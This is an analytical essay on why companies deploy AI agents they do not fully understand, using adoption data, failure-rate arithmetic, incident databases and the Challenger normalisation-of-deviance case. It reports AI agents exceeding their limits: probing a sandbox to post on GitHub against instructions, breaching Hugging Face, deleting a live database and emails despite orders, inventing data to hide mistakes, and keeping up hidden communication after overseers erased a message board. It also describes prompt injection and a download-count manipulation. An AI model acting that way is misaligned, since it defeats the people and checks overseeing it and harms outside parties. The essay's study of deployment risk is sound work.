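Usage targets make the problem worse. Suppose half of all employees would adopt an agent whatever their trial showed, because their manager expects it. One colleague's adoption then favours the agent being good by only 1.3 to 1, instead of 2.3 to 1. Anyone who doesn't know about the pressure will read too much into that adoption. They will also read too much into a high leaderboard place that someone reached with needless tasks. TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI* reports that some workers in the Howdy.com survey copy colleagues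 who are good with AI just to appear competent, and their behaviour is just as easy to misread.

### The spread of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a useful test of this view because most of its early users had no employer telling them to install it. It is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 under another name. Users send it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can run commands, change files and control a browser, and many people also connected it to their email and calendars.

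In late January 2026 Steinberger announced that OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had attracted two million visitors in one week. In the same post he reminded readers that prompt injection was still unsolved across the industry. That same week, security researchers at the networking company Cisco called such agents "a security nightmare". The project's documentation also included a warning that no setup was perfectly secure. Anyone who looked into OpenClaw before installing it would probably have seen both its popularity and the warnings.

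Popularity of this sort is a poor guide to quality, because people can star a project without running it and download counts can be faked. In January, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated the second problem. He uploaded a harmless but suspicious add-on for the agent and used a script to push its download count above 4,000. It became the most downloaded add-on in the project's public collection, and developers in seven countries ran it. Some might have run it without the inflated count, but the episode shows how easily an attacker could exploit people's habit of trusting whatever others seem to use.

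Users who wrote about their reasons often described practical benefits. Federico Viticci, the editor of the Apple news site MacStories, wrote that the agent had taken over an automation he had been running on a paid service. Others were curious about something many people were discussing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought a small computer to experiment with agents of this kind, and repeated a shop assistant's remark that the machines were selling fast. But he was wary of giving OpenClaw itself his private data and passwords. His example suggests that popularity can get people to try a kind of product without making them ignore the dangers of a particular one. Public accounts like these overrepresent enthusiasts, since people who delete an agent after finding no use for it rarely write about it.

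### Whether adopters are copying a real gain

One objection is that people copy their colleagues because agents help. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that most American workers who used AI told Gallup it made them more productive. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, says his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". Even if that is accurate, it describes one exceptional engineer. Amazon's correlation between AI use and output is also weak evidence, because its best engineers may have taken up AI first.

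Workers can also misjudge their own gains. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools, in which programmers from the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no gain. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these results probably understate what programmers gain from them now.

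Evidence from whole companies is less encouraging but also older. Rogelberg cites a February 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research study in which about 90% of some 6,000 executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Few firms used agents for most of that period. The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years.

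At least for programmers, agents are probably useful by now, so copying a colleague who uses a coding agent is often a good decision. But people learn much more from colleagues about how useful an agent is than about its rare failures, because colleagues see the time it saves every day. If an agent causes a serious loss for one user in 200 each year, someone who asks five colleagues about their past year with it will hear of no such loss about 98% of the time.

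## The view that only real use can reveal how agents fail

Developers who favour early release argue that some failures appear only when large numbers of people give an agent real work, so a company that kept testing in private would wait a long time and learn little. A failure too rare for five colleagues to have encountered can still happen every day across all of a company's users. These developers favour iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system in steps, monitors it, and uses any failures to improve the system and its tests before the next step.

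### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of this approach, though it began more cautiously. In 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of today's models, because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, traces that caution to a belief that AI would jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. People who expect such a jump can only practice for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore claims that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

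Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected that this position inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That burden of proof will nearly always favour release, because nobody can have much evidence about how an agent fails in real use before anyone has used it. Brundage had also worked on the 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit and colleagues, which called for developers, deployers and users to agree on baseline practices. The first practice it proposed was to evaluate whether an agent is suitable for its task.

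OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains the company's clearest recent example. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. In one case the model had been told to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction.

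OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads whole sessions and can interrupt them. When it recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards missed some failures, which OpenAI judged to be minor. It then restored limited access for staff, and after several weeks had seen no serious breach. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

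The example supports limited release more than wide release, because OpenAI could easily pause access while only some of its staff had it. The GitHub posting happened during an internal evaluation, which suggests that longer and more realistic tests could find some of these failures without deployment. Still, people who don't sell models accept much of the argument. Reid and colleagues write that assessment before deployment has fundamental limits, and recommend combining simulations, deliberate attacks and observation of real use.

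OpenAI has since called for some evidence of safety earlier in development. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and the proposal applies to training, so it doesn't settle how much a company must know before release.

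### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose an agent makes a certain serious mistake in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of seeing the mistake at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because (1 − p)^n is the chance that every run avoids it. If the mistake happens once in 10,000 runs, a laboratory that runs 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. If customers run the agent a million times a day, the mistake happens about 100 times a day.

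A clean test record can therefore leave room for many failures in use. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330. At a million runs a day, that would still allow about 3,000 failures. OpenAI added a similar caution six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

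A large developer can run 30,000 automated tests, so the number of tests needed doesn't by itself make real use indispensable. The content of the tests matters more. The formula treats each test as a random draw from real use, but if no test drive contains a folder like "Old Street office", p is zero in the laboratory and no number of tests will reveal the mistake. Real use therefore has the advantage when nobody has thought of the situation that causes the mistake. A tester who does suspect a particular situation needs far fewer tests than random testing would. If the mistake happens only in a situation that makes up 1% of real use, and in 1% of those cases, about 300 tests of that situation give a 95% chance of finding it.

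The same formula shows how large a release has to be. The table gives the time needed for a 95% chance that a failure happens at least once.

| Frequency of the failure | Runs needed | At 10,000 runs a day | At 1 million runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 30 days |

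For every row, about three failures will have happened by that time on average. A small release would probably reveal the most common of these failures within days, so wanting to learn from real use doesn't justify skipping that stage. Finding the rarer ones does require wide use, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage three of them would do.

This argument explains the behaviour of developers better than that of deployers. A company that uses an agent to process invoices is rarely trying to find out how agents fail. A business that runs an agent 100 times a day would also meet a one-in-10,000 failure only about once every 100 days, and might well dismiss it as a fluke. Ten thousand such businesses would see 100 cases a day between them, but only someone who collected their reports could recognise the pattern.

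### Whether anyone notices

People learn from real use only if someone notices the failures, records them and shares the results. The early harm also has to be small and reversible, and people have to learn the lessons before many more depend on the agent.

Failures can be hard to notice because a failed run can look like a successful one. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misalignment. In one, a model in training had tried to hide mistakes and had invented missing historical data (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A deployer who doesn't notice invented figures in a spreadsheet learns nothing from the failure.

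Even a developer with full access to its own systems can be slow to notice when its agents fail. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The campaign also says that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an internal board since 12 May. OpenAI erased the board in early July, and three days later the agents found another way to communicate.

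The dates of the six disclosed cases also suggest a delay in detection. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest happened in October 2025, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months. If both are accurate, the October case went unnoticed for more than four months. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls to catch such incidents.

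### What incident databases contain

Others can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, is modeled on the shared records of failures kept in aviation and computer security. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) placed only 11 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 in the group covering agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 in scams and impersonation.

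These counts don't show how common failures are. Atherton explains that the batch included many cases from Kosovo because he had searched for older incidents there. The database can also lag well behind events. The same batch included a widely discussed case from February, in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite her commands to stop. The OECD monitor's larger total of about 19,565 incidents and hazards doesn't help much either, because the monitor collects them from news articles and covers AI of every kind.

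Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate cases from 17 kinds of source for *The Agent Incident Registry*, merged duplicates, and kept 487 records. Of these, 285 describe weaknesses that people reported to vendors or demonstrated in research, and only five of those involved real harm. Much of what the public knows about attacks on agents therefore seems to come from people who looked for weaknesses before anyone was harmed.

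By contrast, real harm occurred in 87 of the registry's 92 accidents, meaning failures in which no attacker was involved. In one of the 92, in July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. The high share of harmful cases fits the claim that real use exposes accidents that tests miss, but it may also mean that people rarely report near misses, even though they could learn the same lesson from them with less harm.

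Even this incomplete record can improve tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with Zhan and colleagues' prompt injection benchmark. Every case in the benchmark involves an attacker, and the cases cover three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, the places where an attack can enter. A developer who relied only on that benchmark would not test for accidents like the one at Replit.

But the registry can't show how often agents fail, because nobody reports the total number of runs. Kumar and colleagues say their data can't support estimates of failure rates. They also didn't analyze whether safeguards had worked, because the public reports seldom gave enough detail.

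### What companies keep to themselves

Investigators need to know what the agent did at each step, which tools it had and how its owner had set it up. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that public databases generally lack this information. Developers and deployers can collect it, but outsiders can't learn from it if companies keep it private.

In December 2025, Kiro, the coding tool that Amazon was urging its developers to use, deleted and recreated a live environment, and customers in part of mainland China lost access to a cost-tracking service for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected. *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a personal blog post that is one of the reports filed with the AI Incident Database, attributes the outage to the tool's autonomy and a lack of mandatory review. Both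 accounts may be partly right, but outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed without Amazon's logs.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that companies will keep most failures private to protect their reputations, so the public will hear mainly about dramatic ones. There is no shared collection of the subtler failures that companies regularly find in their own deployments.

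Disclosure rules could help, but the existing ones leave large gaps. OpenAI has signed a European Union code of practice that gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm. These reports go to authorities, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code also has no clear place for failures that do no measurable damage. In the wiki incident, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks without disclosing it.

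OpenAI's new framework is meant to cover such cases. Any employee can flag one, and the company promises to publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will often involve outside parties, can take longer. The framework is better than silence, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what qualifies. It also doesn't reveal what happens inside the businesses that use OpenAI's models.

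### Lessons that arrive too late

Some early mistakes can't be undone, even when they are small. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting made by its long-running model, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, because the posting contained only a better way to train a small model. If it had contained customer records, closing it would have been too late to keep them private.

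Developers can limit such damage with a staged rollout if each stage lasts long enough for them to learn from it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to find a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, but not to find one that takes weeks to do visible damage, or to investigate a failure and build a new test for it. However, OpenAI restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

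Thirteen days after the launch, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model from the Astra family had added directions to ignore developers' messages when summarizing its own work. By the end of the month, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) was describing a new product, always-on agents called dots that have their own computers and work across whatever apps a customer connects. OpenAI gives dots a separate check before they act, so it had evidently applied some lessons. But it was offering customers agents with more continuous access only weeks after the previous release.

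New models also make old lessons less reliable. OpenAI conceded in an early-2025 statement that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and the sandbox that held its less persistent models is an example. A developer that replaces its model every few months may have to rediscover some failures. Lessons about access last longer, since even a more capable agent can't damage a payroll system it can't reach.

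### People who never agreed to take part

Iterative deployment makes participants in an experiment out of users and people who have never heard of the agent. A customer who installs an agent has at least accepted its terms, but the people whose messages it reads have not, and neither had Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models had reduced safeguards during the test and compromised Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target the company. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI was still notifying outside parties affected in lesser ways by its models in September.

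The Hugging Face breach began in a test, so keeping a model in the laboratory doesn't guarantee that outsiders are safe. Advocates of iterative deployment can fairly say that delay carries risks too. However, a badly contained test is a reason to improve containment, and doesn't show that the public should bear the risk of releasing agents to learn how they fail.

Outside testers can learn more about how agents fail without exposing more people. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could check whether OpenAI notices its own failures, which no public database can do. They would not see a customer's shared drive, so someone at the customer's company still has to notice when a document such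 as a lease goes missing.

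## The view that a run of good results wears down caution

In the two-firm game, a firm deploys an agent if the expected loss from the agent's failures, L, is small enough. A fourth explanation is that people's estimate of L falls as good results accumulate, although L itself may not have changed. A team that checks everything its agent does and finds nothing wrong for three months starts to check less, without anyone deciding to run a larger risk. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who developed it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and called the process the normalisation of deviance.

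### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. Under the original design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers who examined boosters after flights found that it had eroded some of them. After the first such incident, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, calls this response a turning point.

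From then on, engineers treated erosion as known behavior of the joint. When they found slightly worse erosion, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the design. If the shuttle came back safely, the worse erosion became the new standard. The Board likens this body of accepted experience to an elastic waistband.

The damage also came and went, which made it hard to interpret. Several clean flights would follow a bad one, so each repair seemed to have worked. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past the first ring in a joint and reached the backup ring. Engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida, and collecting better temperature data stayed a low priority. A month before Challenger's last launch, NASA marked the joint problem as closed in its reporting system.

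The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). They didn't have enough data to prove the danger, and the company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that engineers had to show that the flight was unsafe, whereas they had once needed to show that a flight was safe.

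The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, described in *An Accident Rooted in History* how NASA and its contractor first didn't recognise the problem, then didn't fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan chose the case because it looked like misconduct, but the archives convinced her that the managers had followed NASA's procedures. She notes in *System Effects* that NASA always stopped flying to correct problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. But the schedule left no room for a thorough study of a problem the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Senior reviewers couldn't easily correct the error because they relied on the project engineers' own analysis, an obstacle Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

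The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared these launches to Russian roulette. The Board thought the comparison possible only in hindsight, since someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. The Board's chapter isn't independent support for Vaughan's view, because she largely wrote it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The disagreement matters for agents because describing the danger again might lead deployers who have drifted to change course, but it won't sway those who know they are gambling.

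### The application to agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were repeating NASA's mistake. He wrote in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (quoted in Willison, 2025) that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although the models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has planted text for them to read. Because things usually go well, he argued, companies relax or drop human oversight and then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had a similar worry and asked whether anyone would care about the problem while no headline-grabbing attack had caused real economic harm.

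The warnings are public, and one came from OpenClaw's creator. Few of the weaknesses recorded in the Agent Incident Registry had done any harm. As with eroded seals on a shuttle that landed safely, people can see them as signs of a coming accident or as proof that the system can tolerate the flaw.

The analogy is also weaker because NASA moved away from a written standard, which allowed no erosion. Barkett and colleagues observe that a young industry has no such standard, so common practice becomes the baseline. Someone who gave OpenClaw access to a mailbox on their first afternoon using it had no earlier caution to lose. Normalisation can explain why people widen an agent's access or stop checking its work, but not why they gave it so much access to begin with.

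Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, used Vaughan's idea in a June 2026 interview with The Register. He said emergency-room nurses respond to every alarm on their first day, but after weeks of false alarms they become less disciplined and eventually miss a real emergency. He expects the same of people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Unlike the false alarms that the nurses learn to ignore, every eroded O-ring in Vaughan's example was a real sign of trouble.

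Brandwine has lectured on the normalisation of deviance since at least 2017, and Amazon tries to guard against it with limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. It prohibits destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges, and generates narrower permissions for each task. He admits that none of this is foolproof, and says Amazon is weighing the risk of untested software against the risk of falling behind, which sounds more like taking a deliberate risk than gradually losing caution.

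### What a clean record proves

Challenger was lost after 24 successful shuttle launches. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 successful flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right (0.99 to the power of 24) and almost 100% if the managers were. The run of successes was therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', although the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

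The condition of the seals was better evidence. In one case, a seal had eroded to a third of the depth at which one had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack. A team could make the same mistake with an agent that tries to delete a live database and fails only because it lacks permission. They might record that the safeguard worked and overlook the attempt.

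A run without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and only for conditions like those the agent has already met. Suppose an agent has drafted replies to suppliers for six months without a serious error, and the company now lets it pay invoices. The agent's record includes no payments. It may also include no attacks, since a criminal gains little by planting instructions for an agent that can only write drafts. Once the agent can send money, attackers have a reason to try, so the new permission itself raises the risk.

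The agent's good record may partly reflect other people's corrections. If an accountant quietly corrected 40 of its drafts, the manager saw a clean record that was partly the accountant's work. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, describes this as a common pattern with opaque new technology. Practitioners work around its problems, so the system seems from a distance to run smoothly. When a problem arises that the workarounds can't handle, others blame human error.

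### Telling drift from justified trust

People should trust a tool more as it improves, and models have improved a great deal. A company that has stopped reviewing every line an agent writes may have learned that it no longer needs to. Barkett and colleagues concede that departing safety researchers and repeatedly revised safety policies are consistent with drift but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They chose three disasters (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Such cases show how drift works, but not how often relaxed rules end in disaster, because nobody investigates when an organisation drops a needlessly strict rule and nothing happens.

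They propose a partial test: comparing the timing of changes in a developer's safety policies with that of other events. If the developer is learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and the rules should become more permissive over time. The test will often be hard to apply, because a new model brings both new safety results and new competition.

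Deployers can ask whether an agent's access is growing faster than the evidence about its severe failures. Suppose an agent may pay invoices of up to $50 without approval and has made 2,000 payments without an error. With 95% confidence, its error rate is below about 1 in 670, so the expected loss is at most about 7.5 cents per payment. If the company raises the limit to $5,000, the expected loss could be as high as $7.50 per payment. Bringing that back down to 7.5 cents would take a record of 200,000 correct payments, even if the larger invoices were no harder to process and attracted no more fraud.

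Instead of waiting for 200,000 payments, the company could hire people to attack the agent, or arrange with its bank that any payment can be reversed within a day. It might also reasonably decide that $7.50 is cheaper than having an accountant check each invoice. In all these cases someone has compared the new risk with the new evidence, whereas under drift the company raises the limit because nothing went wrong at the old one.

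A run of good results may also be evidence about only some kinds of failure. A better model may misread fewer invoices, and staff will notice that within weeks. This is a good reason to check fewer invoices for misreadings, but it doesn't show that the model can resist a planted instruction.

Another sign is how a company reacts to a near miss or a small loss. NASA redefined the damage as acceptable. Amazon called the December 2025 outage involving Kiro minor but still made peer review mandatory for access to production. In March 2026 a briefing note for its retail engineers listed new uses of generative AI, with safeguards "not yet fully established", among the factors behind a series of outages. The company decided to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).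 Amazon appears to have learned from the outages, though it tightened its rules only after they happened.

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is harder to explain by drift, because no incident had forced it. British financial firms give their agents limited authority, which also suggests that caution survives in some places. But drift happens over time, and a single survey can't show whether those limits are loosening.

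### Accidents that happen even if nobody relaxes

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a bleaker explanation of disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that in some systems, the parts interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't follow. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that each event sets off the next before anyone can step in, small faults will sometimes combine into a large accident however careful people are. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built. Safety devices can increase the risk by adding more parts that interact.

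Networks of agents could easily have both properties. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal to have agents respond first when a company's software breaks, with humans called in only if the agents get stuck. He compares this to automating a control system with what he considers the most complex software ever built. Suppose one agent restarts a slow database, a second mistakes the restart for an attack and locks out the staff, and a third restores last week's backup over this week's orders. Each agent would have followed its instructions, but together they would have erased the orders within a minute.

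The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's idea to the attack on Hugging Face. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke in to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The foundation argues that such accidents are inevitable, and even welcome when people can trace their causes, because they prompt better defences. Perrow concluded instead that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies.

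The incident doesn't clearly support Perrow, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. If the campaign Not For Private Gain is right that OpenAI had already erased one message board the agents were using, then OpenAI also had a warning, made a quick fix and kept going, much as NASA did. Three Mile Island is just as ambiguous. Perrow saw a system too complex for its operators to understand, while Barkett and colleagues emphasise years of improvised workarounds that had become normal practice. After almost any large accident, investigators can find both a surprising interaction and a rule that someone had relaxed, so a single case will rarely show which explanation is right.

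Comparisons between companies would be more informative. If drift is the main cause, severe failures should occur mostly at companies that have loosened their controls after long clean records, and companies that kept their controls should do much better with similar systems. On Perrow's account, the number of connections between agents and how fast they act should matter more, and a careful company could have a serious accident in its first week. Nobody has published such a comparison for agents. Researchers have studied air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers as complex operations that mostly avoid catastrophe, which suggests that careful organisation can achieve more than Perrow allowed.

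The two accounts also lead to different precautions. Vaughan thought both shuttle accidents might have been prevented. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which employed her as a researcher and writer, called for an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule. A deployer persuaded by Perrow would instead connect fewer agents to one another and build in delays so that people have time to intervene. They would also be wary of adding another agent to check the first, since the checker could also fail in combination with the other parts.

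## The view that most deployments are limited and reasonable bets

A company that deploys an agent it doesn't fully understand may have judged that the agent can't do much harm. Employers also hire people without knowing how they will turn out, and usually limit what new staff can access at first. On this view, most deployers know that they don't fully understand their agents. They restrict what the agent can reach, keep a person involved, and accept the remaining failures because the agent saves more than those failures cost. A company could make that choice even if it had no competitors or usage targets and had not become less cautious.

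### The break-even failure rate

Suppose an agent saves a company $20 on each task, mostly in staff time, but occasionally makes a serious mistake that costs $5,000. On average, the company comes out ahead if the agent makes that mistake in fewer than 1 in 250 tasks. If the company keeps backups and delays every payment by a day, so that it can undo most of the damage and a mistake costs only $500, the limit rises to 1 in 25.

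The company rarely knows p. After a short trial, its engineers might know only that the rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The table shows the average gain or loss per task at several rates in that range.

| Failure rate | If a failure costs $5,000 | If a failure costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | gain of $19.50 | gain of $19.95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | gain of $15 | gain of $19.50 |
| 1 in 250 | break-even | gain of $18 |
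| 1 in 100 | loss of $30 | gain of $15 |

When a failure costs $500, the agent is profitable at every rate in the range, so the company can reasonably deploy it without finding out which rate is correct. When a failure costs $5,000, the decision depends on which of two reasonable ways the company uses to represent its uncertainty about the rate. If it treats every rate in the range as equally likely, the average rate is about 1 in 200, and it should expect to lose about $5 per task. If it instead spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is as likely as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 465, and it should expect to gain about $9 per task.

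A company also needs less testing when failures are cheaper. To be 95% confident that the rate of serious failures is below 1 in 250, it would need about 750 trial tasks without one. For a rate below 1 in 25, about 75 would be enough.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a more cautious rule, under which users hand over a task only if even a high estimate of the error rate would be acceptable. They might do this because a single bad failure can outweigh many small gains. A company following the rule would turn down the agent in the example if a failure cost $5,000 and accept it if a failure cost $500. But people learn about an agent by giving it work, so a company that never hands over a certain kind of task doesn't find out how well the agent would do it.

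The $5,000 is an average, and it may include rare failures that cost far more. Suppose one failure in 1,000 costs $5 million, perhaps because the agent leaks the entire customer database. The average cost of a failure roughly doubles and the break-even rate falls to 1 in 500, but a trial of 750 tasks would almost certainly not reveal the problem. One such failure might also bankrupt a small company, however good its average looked. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) argues for limiting the consequences of failure for a similar reason, which is that the benefits of automation build up gradually, whereas the damage can happen all at once and be hard to reverse. A spending cap, or a database that the agent can't export, may therefore be more useful to a deployer than a better estimate of p.

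### Paying someone to check

A company can also have a person check the agent's work. If a check costs $10 and catches every serious mistake, the company gains $10 per task whatever the failure rate. If each failure costs $5,000, skipping the check is better only when the failure rate is below 1 in 500.

According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is above 1 − c/w, where c is the cost of a person's time and w is the cost of an error. In the example, the threshold is 99.8%, or 98% if a failure costs $500. An agent could in principle apply this rule to each action and ask for help only when needed, but this works only if it estimates its own accuracy well.

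Checking only part of the work is sometimes cheapest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the cost per action as r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa), where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed work. If h is below r, the cheapest choice of a is (r − h)/(2βh), or 1 if the formula gives more than that. With β at 1.5, a company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if the expected harm is 30% of the cost of a review, but only 8% if it is 80%. If the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, the company should check everything.

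The company therefore needs to know h quite precisely, but h includes the failure rate, which in the earlier example could be off by a factor of 100. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes that, instead of guessing, the deployer run the agent on representative cases, calculate the reliability and cost of different review policies, and pick the cheapest one that meets its target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises deployers to match human oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, and to give agents more freedom as they perform reliably. Both papers describe what a careful deployer would do, so the reasonable-bet view still needs evidence that deployers behave this way.

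### How teams with working agents limit the stakes

Some of the best evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had systems in production or in pilots. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps these systems ran before a person stepped in, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than five.

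In interviews, teams described how they limited the damage from failures. One agent that investigated software faults could read production systems but not change them, so it wrote bug reports for engineers. Other teams made agents work in a sandbox and checked the results before anything reached live systems. Teams also reported starting with their own employees, who could spot mistakes with less harm done than if customers had found them. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only inside a sandbox.

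These teams seem to have known that their agents were unreliable. Respondents ranked technical performance, which included reliability, as their top development challenge far more often than governance or compliance. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents reached production despite this problem because teams restricted what the agents could do. The rewards were also fairly concrete. Of 66 respondents, 80% cited higher productivity as a reason for using agents.

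Teams rarely measured failure rates formally. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Among 31 survey respondents, 74% relied on people to judge whether output was correct, the most common method. Skipping formal measurement may be sensible if an expert reviews each result before anyone acts on it, because the review limits the damage from failures even if the company doesn't know how often they happen. It is harder to defend when mistakes surface late. An insurance team learned of some errors only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment, so it would have struggled to estimate either number in the break-even calculation.

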